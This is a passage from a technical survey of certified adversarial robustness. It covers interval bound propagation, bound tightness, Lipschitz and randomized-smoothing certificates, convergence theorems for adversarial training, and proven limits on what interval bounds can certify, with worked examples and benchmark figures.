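IBP still certifies everything it certified before if ε decreases, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one and every IBP interval stays the same or shrinks. The certificates also still hold for some increase in ε, since the bounds change continuously with ε. But a total loss just under ln 2 is compatible with an example whose bound is barely above zero, and the certificate for that example may hold for only a tiny increase.

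The argument also doesn't cover images outside the training set. Certified accuracy is still a lower bound on true robust accuracy there, because soundness holds for any image, but the theorem doesn't guarantee zero certified error. Its assumptions restrict the training inputs but not their labels, so it applies even if someone labels every training image by tossing a coin. With a small enough radius and a wide enough network, training still reaches 100% certified accuracy on those images with high probability. On new images with coin-toss labels, the same network will be right about half the time, and its certified accuracy can be no higher than that.

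Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, distinguish certified accuracy on a data set from its expected value over the distribution the data come from, and note that Hoeffding's inequality connects the two. For 10,000 independent held-out images, the inequality puts them within about 1.4 percentage points of each other with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to the training set, because it requires images that played no part in choosing the weights.

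Mangal and colleagues also prove that the expected value is a lower bound on the network's accuracy against any adversary who stays within the radius. The proof assumes that inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2ε apart and that no perturbation within the radius changes the correct label.

A new image in use has no label, so a verifier can prove only that the prediction stays the same throughout the box. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in certificates, that a confidently wrong prediction can have such a certificate too.

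### Agreement without convergence

Zero certified error is sufficient for the two accuracies to agree, but not necessary. For example, a classifier whose weights are all zero can output 0.5 for every input. On a data set with equally many examples of two classes, it is right on one class and wrong on the other under any perturbation, so its true robust accuracy is 50% at every radius. Because its weights are zero, its IBP intervals have zero width, and its IBP-certified accuracy is also 50%. The two accuracies agree for this useless classifier on any data, seen or unseen.

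Its certified loss never comes near zero. The loss is 0.474 on the examples it gets right and 0.974 on the others. The average is 0.724, and the ln 2 inequality gives no information at that value.

Something similar may have happened in the experiment on two digits, where the networks trained at the larger radii did no better than guessing. Those networks probably gave the same answer for every image, in which case IBP measured their robustness exactly.

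Linear classifiers are a less contrived case. IBP is exact for a single linear layer when the subtraction of class scores is merged into that layer, so certified accuracy equals true robust accuracy for any weights and any radius. The linear MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had a true robust accuracy of at most 0.1% at ε = 0.25, and IBP would have given the correct figure.

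Brau and colleagues call robustness and certifiability "logically independent". Their example of a certifiable model that is not robust is also a linear classifier, one with small margins. For the opposite case, they describe a network trained on heavily altered images, which may be very hard to fool even though nobody has a way to prove it.

A small gap between the two accuracies is no reason by itself to trust a network. Convergence to zero certified error is a stronger result than agreement, because it puts both accuracies at 100% on the training data. It follows that the network is robust on that data and that IBP measures this robustness accurately.

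### Why adversarial training gives no such equality

Adversarial training also has convergence theorems. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves one for ReLU networks of any depth and for any attack, meaning any rule that turns the current weights and an input into an allowed perturbed input. Close to its random starting point, a very wide network is almost linear in its weights, so the loss is almost convex. The proof can then treat the attack as choosing a new loss function at every step, and apply results from online learning that hold however those functions are chosen.

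By the theorem, the loss under the attack is, at some step, at most slightly higher than the smallest worst-case loss among networks near the starting point. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, Gao and colleagues also show that this smallest worst-case loss is close to zero if the network is wide enough, under an assumption about what such networks can represent. For these networks, adversarial training therefore brings the loss under the attack close to zero.

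When that loss is low enough, attacked accuracy on the training set is 100%. This is only an upper bound, so true robust accuracy and certified accuracy can still be anything from 0 to 100%. Attacked accuracy alone guarantees that all three are equal only when it is 0%, because the other two cannot be higher.

The definition of an attack even includes the rule that leaves every input unchanged. With that rule, adversarial training is ordinary training, and the theorem guarantees only a low ordinary loss, which a model with no robustness can also have. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, on data built from robust and non-robust features, ordinary training converges to a global minimum that is not robust.

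Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit: their guarantee concerns the attack used in training, and they leave open whether it extends to a larger family of attacks. Their explicit result needs a width exponential in the number of input coordinates. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) replaces this with a polynomial for well-separated training data and standard ReLUs, but its bound is also on the loss under the training attack. Wang and colleagues summarise the two papers as showing that the attack is nearly optimal, which is more than either theorem proves.

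If training used a perfect attack, one that always finds the worst point in the box, the loss under the attack would be the worst-case loss, and a value near zero would put true robust accuracy at 100%. But such an attack would have to solve the NP-hard problem from the first section for every image at every step. Even with such an attack, certified accuracy could be low, as it is for the one-input network at ε = 0.3.

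Real attacks have failed badly in many training runs. To save time, people often train against FGSM, the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, instead of the slower PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes runs in which accuracy under PGD suddenly fell to 0% on the training data, and names this failure catastrophic overfitting. According to *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under FGSM rises sharply at the same moment, on both training and test images. The network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images.

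Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. In one run, accuracy on validation images under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data, while the network stayed robust to FGSM. Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches and compared them with their running average, which stayed robust. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD lost 69–77% of its value. Robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack also failed to reveal the collapse, rising to 86%.

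If the network misclassifies any point in the box around a training image, a sound lower bound on the margin is at or below zero, so the image adds at least ln 2 to the total certified loss.

A low enough certified loss also guarantees a minimum distance between the training inputs and the point where the network's prediction switches, which a low ordinary loss does not. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses ordinary training of a network with two ReLUs on two inputs, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The most robust network switches its prediction at 0, halfway between them. Gradient descent moves the switching point towards 0, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps. If the same network had a total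 certified logistic loss below ln 2 at ε = 0.9, the switching point would have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Some weights achieve this loss, but that doesn't show that training finds them quickly.

Gao and colleagues remark that their analysis extends to certified training. Wang and colleagues disagree, arguing that the analysis requires a concrete perturbed input. Wang and colleagues seem to be right about IBP, at least without substantial changes to the proof. The step that treats the network as almost linear in its weights applies to the network's output at an actual input, and an IBP bound generally does not correspond to any actual input.

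### Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing

The four-step argument uses nothing about IBP except that it is sound, so it should carry over to other certificates that are sound for the same network. One family relies on the Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance r changes the vector of class scores by at most L·r. With ordinary Euclidean distance in place of the box, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

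(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

No perturbation smaller than the certified radius can make another class overtake the first. If L is at least as large as the network's true Lipschitz constant, this certificate is sound and deterministic, and it applies to the network itself. A Lipschitz-certified accuracy of 100% on a data set therefore implies a true robust accuracy of 100% on that data set.

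Certification with a Lipschitz bound L can be loose too. L can be obtained with little computation by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. In the one-input network, each of the two linear layers has the constant √2 and the ReLUs have the constant 1, so L is 2. With a single output, the certified radius is the output divided by L, which is 0.5/2 = 0.25. IBP fails on the same network at exactly this radius, although the function is constant and so its true Lipschitz constant is zero.

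Whether a small loss implies a small gap depends on the loss function. Some of these networks are trained with a hinge loss, which is √2·L·ε minus the margin when that is positive and zero otherwise. Zero hinge loss certifies every example, but a small positive loss guarantees little, because every example could fall just short of the required margin. Another option is to subtract √2·L·ε from the correct class's score and then use cross-entropy. An uncertified example then has a loss of at least ln 2, so the earlier inequality holds again.

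Some Lipschitz networks even have equal certified and true robust accuracy at every radius. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose output equals the distance to the decision boundary. The certified radius is then the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, so the agreement does not depend on the training loss or the data.

Randomized smoothing fits the argument less well. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define a new classifier g. The answer of g for an image is the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the image. If f returns the top class with probability p and every other class with probability at most q, then g gives the same answer within the Euclidean radius

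(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g. Suppose the base classifier f misclassifies an image and a tiny region around it but is right everywhere else. The noise almost never lands in that region, so g classifies the image correctly and can be certified at a large radius, even though f does not classify it correctly. A certified accuracy of 100% for g therefore implies nothing about the true robust accuracy of f.

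The conclusion holds for g itself only with high probability, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from noisy copies of the image, 100,000 of them in most of their experiments, and accept a probability of at most 0.001 that a certificate is false. In a set of 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. They therefore call the resulting score approximate certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues show that the formula for the radius is itself a Lipschitz certificate for a transformed version of the smoothed scores, so the argument would apply to g without qualification if the probabilities were exact.

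Sampling also breaks the agreement that IBP gives for a constant classifier. If f always returns the same class, g is robust at every radius. But 100,000 samples that all return that class show only that p is very probably at least 0.99993, which certifies a radius of about 3.8σ. Beyond that radius, certified accuracy is zero even though true robust accuracy is unchanged.

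## Does certified training make the bounds tight?

Certified training can succeed by raising the margin or by bringing the bound closer to the true worst case. Mao and colleagues measure how close the bound is with a ratio called tightness (τ), which is the width of the smallest box that contains the network's outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. Tightness lies between 0 and 1, and IBP is exact when τ is 1. The one-input network from the first section has a tightness of 0 because its output is constant but its IBP interval has width 4ε.

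### Where the absolute value goes

Mao and colleagues begin with deep linear networks, which are stacks of linear layers with no ReLUs between them. Such a network computes a single linear function, given by the product of its weight matrices, but IBP can still be loose on it. For two layers W₁ and W₂, and an input box with radius ε in every coordinate, the output radii are

smallest box: |W₂W₁|ε,  IBP box: |W₂||W₁|ε.

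Both boxes have the same centre. Multiplying the matrices first gives the smallest box because contributions of opposite sign can cancel. IBP takes absolute values in each layer before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation.

With W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and W₂ = [1, 1], the hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output adds them to give 2x₁, so the output can move by 2ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of 2ε and adds the two, for a total of 4ε. The tightness is 2ε/(4ε) = 0.5.

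If the −1 is changed to 1, both hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂, so the output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and can move by 4ε. The IBP radius is still 4ε, so the tightness τ doubles to 1, but only because the network has become twice as sensitive to its input. A higher τ is therefore not always an improvement.

For a linear network whose output is the margin, τ is the fraction of the true robust radius that IBP can certify. Suppose the margin is m at the original image and can fall by at most s·ε within the box. The network is then robust at every radius below m/s, and IBP certifies it at every radius below τ·m/s. If m is 1, the first of the two networks above is robust below 0.5, but IBP certifies it only below 0.25.

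The certification gap at radius ε, with IBP as the verifier, therefore consists of the images whose true robust radius lies between ε and ε/τ. Its size depends on τ and on how many images fall in that range.

A network with more than two classes has one score difference for each wrong class. Mao and colleagues prove that the smallest box around these differences is enough to determine whether an image is robust, so IBP would be an exact verifier for a network with τ = 1 on these differences.

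In a ReLU network, computing the smallest box is as hard as verification. Mao and colleagues therefore use a local version of tightness. They fix the on/off pattern of the ReLUs at the original image, remove the neurons that are off, and apply the formula to the linear network that remains. The result is exact for input boxes so small that no ReLU switches.

To test the local version on larger boxes, they computed the exact tightness of small networks with mixed-integer programming, a slow optimisation method. On MNIST, the local version was off by at most 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05, and by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, its error stayed below 0.3% for an adversarially trained network, and it overestimated the tightness of an IBP-trained network by about 1.2%.

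### The sign condition for exact bounds

In a two-layer linear network, an input can affect an output through any hidden neuron, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. By the triangle inequality, IBP is exact for such a network if and only if no input is connected to an output by two paths whose contributions have opposite signs. The example with τ = 0.5 fails this condition because x₂ reaches the output by one path that contributes 1 and another that contributes −1. Non-negative weights always satisfy the condition, but they severely limit what a network can compute.

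The condition also restricts which functions the network can compute. If no weight is zero, four paths connect any two inputs to any two outputs through a given hidden neuron. The product of the four paths' contributions is positive because each weight appears in it twice. If IBP is exact, each contribution has the same sign as the total effect of its input on its output. The product of the four total effects must then be positive too, so any three of their signs determine the fourth.

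In a network with d inputs and d outputs, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs free, for example those in one row and one column of the product matrix. With d = 10, that is 19 signs out of 100. By the same argument, a network with 784 input pixels and ten output class scores has 793 free signs out of 7,840.

For an image classifier, the condition means that if brightening either of two pixels raises the score for "8", then for every other digit, both pixels must raise the score or both must lower it. A classifier cannot meet the condition if both pixels raise the score for "8" but only one raises the score for "3".

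The matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] breaks the rule for four effects, so no two-layer linear network without zero weights can compute it and have exact IBP bounds. But a network whose first layer is the identity matrix, which contains zeros, can do both. The restriction also disappears when the network has only one output, as in a two-class problem. In deeper networks, the condition is stricter because more paths have to agree in sign.

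### Tightness before training

Random weights are far from meeting this condition. The sum of w random terms of either sign typically has a size of about √w, while the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to w. For a two-layer linear network with normally distributed weights and w hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues derive a tightness of about √(π/(2w)), which is 0.056 at width 500. This is the ratio of the two boxes' average radii, which differs slightly from the average ratio. In a wide ReLU network, about half the neurons are off, which raises the tightness by a factor of √2, to about 0.08.

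The random network in the convergence theorem fits this pattern. At 80,000 neurons, its true margin loss is about 0.005 times its IBP margin loss, based on the earlier figures.

Depth loosens the bounds further. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness of a random linear network with L layers is at most that of a two-layer network as wide as its narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). At a width of 500, tightness is at most 0.0031 for four layers and 0.00018 for six.

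Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* for random orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. With n neurons per layer, the smallest box containing the outputs is about √(2n/π) times as wide as the input box, however many layers there are. The IBP box grows by that factor at every layer, which is about 18 for n = 500.

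Numerical analysts call the cause the wrapping effect. If you turn a square by 45°, the smallest upright square around it is √2 times as wide as the original. If you turn the original square by another 45°, it fits its old box again, but IBP turns the enlarged square instead, which gives a box twice as wide as the original.

### Tightness and box width

"Tightness" can also mean the absolute width of the IBP interval (the upper bound minus the lower bound), as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) use it in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. They calculated that a common way of choosing the initial weights multiplies the average width by √n/4 at each layer, where n is the number of inputs to a neuron. One fully connected layer in their experiments has 32,768 inputs, which gives a factor of 45. They instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n,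 which keeps the average width the same from layer to layer.

This gives IBP training a much better starting point, but it does not change τ, because smaller weights shrink the true output box and the IBP box by the same factor. In the worked example, dividing W₂ by 10 gives a true radius of 0.2ε and an IBP radius of 0.4ε, so τ is still 0.5.

Mao and colleagues measured tightness and certified loss in networks that start from the weights that Shi and colleagues recommend. As they added layers, tightness fell exponentially, while the certified loss went down slightly. After training at very small radii, tightness and the certified loss at the training radius were also both very low.

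### The theorem that IBP training raises tightness

Mao and colleagues also prove a theorem about how training changes τ in a deep linear network. Let R(ε) be the average certified loss and R(0) the ordinary loss. The difference R(ε) − R(0) is the part of the loss that comes from the box. Under the theorem's assumptions,

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0,

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. A small gradient step that lowers the box part of the loss therefore raises tightness, or at least does not lower it, to first order.

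The theorem assumes that input values are at most 1 in size, and that the true effect and the IBP effect have the same ratio τ for every pair of input and output. It also assumes that the weights influence the true effects much less than the IBP effects. In relative terms, the gradient of each true effect can be at most c times as large as that of the corresponding IBP effect, where c satisfies

2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c,

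and M is the largest sum of absolute true effects on any one output.

In the proof, the weights move slightly in the direction that raises τ. This shrinks all the IBP radii, and the condition on c ensures that the class scores shift too little to cancel the benefit.

This condition gets stricter as M grows. For M = 5, c can be at most about 0.084. For M = 440, the value for the random two-layer ReLU network with 784 inputs in the convergence theorem, c can be at most about 0.0011. The true function would then have to barely change when the weights change in ways that alter the IBP box considerably. If so, it isn't surprising that lowering the loss computed from the box raises the ratio.

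The theorem also doesn't cover the ordinary loss R(0), which is part of the training objective. The gradient of R(0) could reduce tightness, possibly by more than the box part of the objective increases it. Mao and colleagues formalised all their proofs in Lean, so the remaining doubt is whether real training meets the theorem's assumptions.

Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem does not require tightness to increase. The weights barely move in its proof, so the true radius stays far below the IBP radius and tightness stays almost zero. IBP still certifies every training image by the end of training, because the permitted ε is so small that training can raise the margins above even the loose IBP radius.

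### Tightness in trained networks

IBP training greatly increases tightness at realistic radii. Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. Tightness rose with the radius under IBP training, reaching 0.98, but barely changed under PGD adversarial training.

At radii of 0.005 and below, the higher tightness came with lower clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy. At 0.01 and above, clean accuracy was still lower, but certified accuracy was higher.

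They also compared five training methods on a four-layer network: PGD; IBP; SABR, which propagates a smaller box placed inside the full one; IBP-R, which uses IBP bounds only as a weak penalty; and COLT, which does not use IBP bounds. The certified accuracies for SABR and IBP come from MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, with a limit of 200 seconds per image. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences between those rows and the others may not mean much.

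| Training method | τ at 2/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | τ at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

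Tighter networks have lower clean accuracy at both radii, but how their certified accuracy compares depends on the radius. At 2/255, the IBP network is by far the tightest and has the lowest certified accuracy, 51.3%, compared with 57.7% for SABR and 62.0% for IBP-R. At 8/255, SABR and IBP are both almost exact and have higher certified accuracy than the two looser methods.

Mao and colleagues also trained a seven-layer network with SABR at radius 2/255, varying the size of the propagated box as a share of the full perturbation box. A share of 1 is ordinary IBP training. Reducing the share to 0.4 lowered tightness below 0.5 and improved both clean and certified accuracy. Across several radii, tightness depended mainly on the size of the propagated box and much less on the radius the network was trained to withstand. They conclude that high tightness is generally unnecessary for robustness.

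Tightness also depends on the network's depth. With IBP training at 2/255, tightness fell with depth up to seven layers and then rose, while IBP-certified accuracy on the training set did the opposite. Mao and colleagues interpret the rise in tightness as a sign that training has to constrain the weights of very deep networks more strongly to offset the looseness that depth adds.

Extra width had no such drawback on the training set, where IBP-certified accuracy kept improving up to 16 times the standard width while tightness gradually declined. Mao and colleagues saw the same trade-off at radius 0.1 when they widened a fully connected MNIST network from 100 to 400 neurons per layer. Tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803, but certified accuracy rose from 67.7% to 79.9%.

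A theoretical result by Mao and colleagues gives a reason to expect width to help even after training. They consider a linear network that compresses data into k dimensions and then reconstructs them. If the data have only k dimensions, the network can reconstruct every point perfectly. But when the k directions are chosen at random in a high-dimensional space, the radius of the smallest output box grows in proportion to √k, and the radius of the IBP box grows in proportion to k. A narrow layer can therefore inflate the boxes around images even when it loses no information about the images themselves.

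### Loose bounds with a small certification gap

The five-method comparison includes no attacked accuracies, so it cannot show which network is more robust. The IBP network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 could be anywhere from its certified accuracy of 51.3% to its clean accuracy of 63.0%, a range that includes SABR's certified accuracy of 57.7%.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retrains the main certified methods under common conditions, supplies the missing upper bounds for larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the IBP-trained network had an attacked accuracy of 56.10%, which is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. For the network trained with MTL-IBP, MN-BaB certified 64.41% of the images, which is a lower bound. The MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy is therefore at least 8.3 percentage points higher.

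Interval bounds are much looser for the MTL-IBP network than for the IBP-trained network. Using IBP as the verifier, *CTBENCH* certified 54.22% of the images for the IBP-trained network but only 0.62% for the MTL-IBP network. The MTL-IBP network has an attacked accuracy of 67.69%, and its certification gap is at least 63.8 points under IBP but at most 3.3 points under MN-BaB. Its MN-BaB-certified accuracy is therefore close to its true robust accuracy, while its IBP-certified accuracy is far below it.

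The definition of local tightness suggests why. It fixes the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, so it measures only the precision IBP loses when the network is linear. A verifier that tracks how neurons depend on the input doesn't lose this precision. One way to do this is affine arithmetic, which Krukowski and colleagues adapt to neural networks. It stores each neuron as a linear formula in shared variables, so opposite terms cancel, and it is exact on linear layers.

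The remaining difficulty for such a verifier is the ReLUs that can switch within the box. *CTBENCH* reports that these make up only 1.53% to 3.42% of all neurons in the MTL-IBP network. Branch and bound can therefore still be manageable on a network with a very low τ.

However, low tightness does not guarantee this. MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images for PGD-trained networks, even with 1,000 seconds per image. In *CTBENCH*'s experiments, adversarially trained networks also had more ReLUs that switched than networks from certified training.

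Across methods, *CTBENCH* reports a perfect negative correlation between tightness and certified accuracy at the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the larger radii, all the networks were much tighter, and there was no clear relationship. High tightness brings certified accuracy closer to true robustness when IBP is the verifier. But a network can be robust without high tightness, and can also have a small certification gap without it under a stronger verifier.

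### Recurrent networks

Some architectures satisfy the sign condition by design, at least in part. A recurrent network updates an internal state with each token it processes, so running it on a long text is like running a very deep network. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, examine when IBP remains useful in recurrent networks.

Mamba, a recurrent architecture for language, updates each component of its state by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 and adding a new input. Because the multipliers are never negative, an input's contribution to later states never changes sign. Xie and Alanwar prove that the recurrence therefore adds no looseness beyond what IBP introduces when computing each step's multipliers and inputs.

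A rotating state behaves very differently. One example multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.6·[[1, 1], [−1, 1]] at every step, which shrinks its length by a factor of 0.85 before the new input arrives. With inputs between −ε and ε, the length of the state never exceeds 4.7ε. IBP replaces the matrix entries with their absolute values, which stretches the box by a factor of 1.2 per step. After 50 steps, the IBP radius is about 23,000ε. In LSTMs and GRUs, two older recurrent designs, the IBP box can also grow while the true dynamics contract.

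Even in the favourable architectures, IBP is not tight without certified training. Xie and Alanwar trained small two-layer networks to classify film reviews and divided the loss of margin that IBP computes by the true loss for very small perturbations. The inverse of this ratio corresponds to the tightness τ. In the ordinarily trained networks with non-negative multipliers, IBP overstated the loss by a factor of 508 to 178,000. The factor did not grow substantially when they lengthened the text before the review from 256 to 4,096 tokens, so the looseness came from the individual steps and layers. After certified training, the factor was 1.65 to 2.01, or a tightness of 0.50 to 0.61.

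## Are there limits to what interval bounds can certify?

If IBP fails on a robust network, a different network that computes the same function might still pass. Such a network always exists if a small error is acceptable, but no network makes IBP exact at every radius, even for three points on a line.

### Nearly exact bounds for any function

Baader and colleagues proved the main positive result in 2020. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance δ above zero. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box in the region,

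[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP interval of the network ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on the box. A single point also counts as a box, so the network's output is within δ of f everywhere.

The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each. A final ReLU clips each network's output, so its interval never extends beyond the height of the slice. For a given box, IBP is exact on the slices well below l, which are full everywhere, and on the slices well above u, which are empty. It is also exact on the slices between l and u, because they actually range from empty to full within the box. Only the few slices next to l and u can add an error, at most δ at each end.

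Baader and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 3x − x³ and five slices, which corresponds to δ = 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], f takes values from −2 to 2, and the network's IBP interval is [−2, 1.2]. IBP is still sound, although 1.2 is less than 2, because the interval has to contain the values of the network, which only approximates f.

If a complete verifier has shown that a two-class network is robust on certain images, applying the theorem to that network's output, with δ smaller than the smallest worst-case margin on those images, gives a new network that IBP certifies on all of them. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find such a network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. They leave open how large the network has to be and whether ordinary training can find it.

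### The cost of building such a network

Each slice is built from local bumps, which are small ReLU networks that output 1 on a chosen box and fall to 0 just outside it. The proof places these bumps on a grid fine enough to approximate f. A grid with ten steps per pixel has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells for an MNIST image.

In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. Their construction is also exponential in the size of the function's domain, and they asked whether an efficient one could exist. If a fast method could turn any network into one with nearly the same outputs and nearly exact interval bounds, running IBP once on the whole input region would give the approximate range of the original network.

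But finding that range is hard. A network can encode a logical formula by outputting a value near 1 for inputs that satisfy it and near 0 for all others. The top of the range is then near 1 if the formula can be satisfied and near 0 if it can't, so an estimate with an error below 1/2 is enough to decide which is true. (If larger errors are allowed, the problem is trivial for outputs between 0 and 1, because 1/2 is always an acceptable estimate of both ends.) Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that the problem is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption about complexity classes. They conclude that constructing a provably robust network is hard even for someone who already has a robust one.

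This hardness result applies to arbitrary networks when the bounds must be good on every box. Certifying a finite training set is much easier. A network can have a separate bump for each training image, which covers the perturbation box around the image and is added to the score of the image's class. IBP returns exactly 1 for a bump on any box inside it, and exactly 0 on any box that doesn't overlap it. So if any two images of different classes differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel, IBP certifies the whole training set at radius ε. A bump for an MNIST image needs a few thousand ReLUs, so all 60,000 images need hundreds of millions, far fewer than the 10⁴⁰ neurons in the convergence theorem's example.

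Such a network is a lookup table. It gives every class a score of 0 on any new image outside all the bumps, so it is useless as a classifier. In practice, it is difficult to find a network that IBP can certify and that also works on new images.

### Three points and every radius

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove the main negative result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Their data set has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. They call a network completely robust if it classifies every point correctly at every radius below half the smallest distance between two points. Here that means every radius below 1. No classifier could do better, because the boxes around neighbouring points touch at radius 1. A network is completely provably robust if IBP certifies all the points at all of these radii. They prove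 that no ReLU network of any shape or size is completely provably robust on these three points.

Complete robustness itself is easy to achieve. The network

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

computes 1 − |x|, which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. On the box [−ε, ε] around the middle point, the true minimum is 1 − ε. IBP treats the two ReLUs as independent and gives 1 − 2ε, so it certifies the middle point only at radii below 0.5.

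Other weights can raise that limit but never remove it. Any completely robust network must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because its sign changes there, so some operation in the network has to merge these two inputs into the same value. Copying a number or multiplying it by a non-zero constant merges nothing. A ReLU merges two different values only by setting both to zero, which also sets everything between them to zero. An addition merges two pairs of numbers if they have the same sum, and the midpoint of the two pairs then has that sum as well. Mirman and colleagues show that in each case IBP already reaches the merged value from a slightly smaller box that excludes both −1 and 1. The interval for the middle point therefore contains 0 at some radius below 1, and the certificate fails.

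In the network for 1 − |x|, the merging operation is the addition. The two ReLUs output (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. No input produces the midpoint of these pairs, (0.5, 0.5), but IBP includes it from radius 0.5 onwards, the same radius at which the certificate starts to fail.

The theorem does not rule out certification at any particular radius below 1. For a given ε, consider

f(x) = 1 − c·ReLU(x − ε) − c·ReLU(−x − ε), with c > 1/(2 − 2ε).

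On the middle box both ReLUs are off, and the output is exactly 1. On each outer box one ReLU is on, and the output is at most 1 − c(2 − 2ε), which is negative, so IBP certifies all three points. c must exceed 5 at radius 0.9 and 50 at radius 0.99. So every radius below 1 has a suitable network, but no single network is suitable for all of them.

The same holds for any finite data set, by the approximation theorem. At 99.9% of half the smallest distance, the boxes around the points are still separate, so a continuous function can take the right value on each box, and some network approximates this function with nearly exact interval bounds. Smaller boxes only make the intervals narrower. The impossibility theorem therefore concerns only radii very close to half the smallest distance, though a badly chosen network can fail over a wider range.

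### One hidden layer

Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit that applies at smaller radii, for networks with one hidden layer. The data are the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1. Without a certificate, one hidden layer is enough for any one-dimensional data set: they add up one tent-shaped bump per point, at three ReLUs each, and the result is completely robust. But IBP cannot certify any such network, however wide, at radius α on

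⌈2/α⌉ + 5

or more of the alternating points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For α = 0.5, the limit is nine points.

This is because a ReLU in the only hidden layer stays on once it has switched on. Suppose the output alternates between −1 and 1 across the nine points. It then changes by 2 over each gap of length 2, so its slope must reach at least 1 in absolute value in every gap, with the sign alternating from one gap to the next. There are eight gaps, so the slope changes seven times, by at least 2 each time, for a total change of at least 14. Each change comes from ReLUs that switch on there and stay on to the left or right end of the line. At one of the two end points, the absolute slopes of the active ReLUs therefore add up to at least 7.

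Most of these slopes cancel in the network itself, but IBP adds their absolute values. If no ReLU switches inside the last box, the output interval has a radius of at least 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 around a centre of −1 or 1, so it contains 0. The full proof also covers ReLUs that do switch inside the box.

The theorem depends on a condition that is easy to overlook. Its definition of a classifier requires an output of exactly −1 or 1 at the points themselves, and the limit disappears if only the sign has to be right. Take an output bias of −1 and eight hidden neurons ReLU(x − k), where k is 2.5, 4.5 and so on up to 16.5, with the output weights

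2, −8, 24, −72, 216, −648, 1944, −5832.

IBP certifies this network on all nine points at radius 0.5. At the third point, for example, the first ReLU's output lies between 3 and 4 and the second's between 1 and 2, so the network's output is at most −1 + 2·4 − 8·1 = −1. Each new weight is large enough to outweigh the looseness from the earlier ReLUs, but this makes the outputs at the nine points grow in magnitude, from −1 to −4,374. The theorem therefore limits only networks whose outputs are equally large at all the points, and the abstract's claim about every one-hidden-layer network is too broad.

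A second hidden layer removes the limit even with outputs of exactly −1 and 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, use a step function made of two nested ReLUs, such as

2 − ReLU(2 − 2·ReLU(x − 2.5)),

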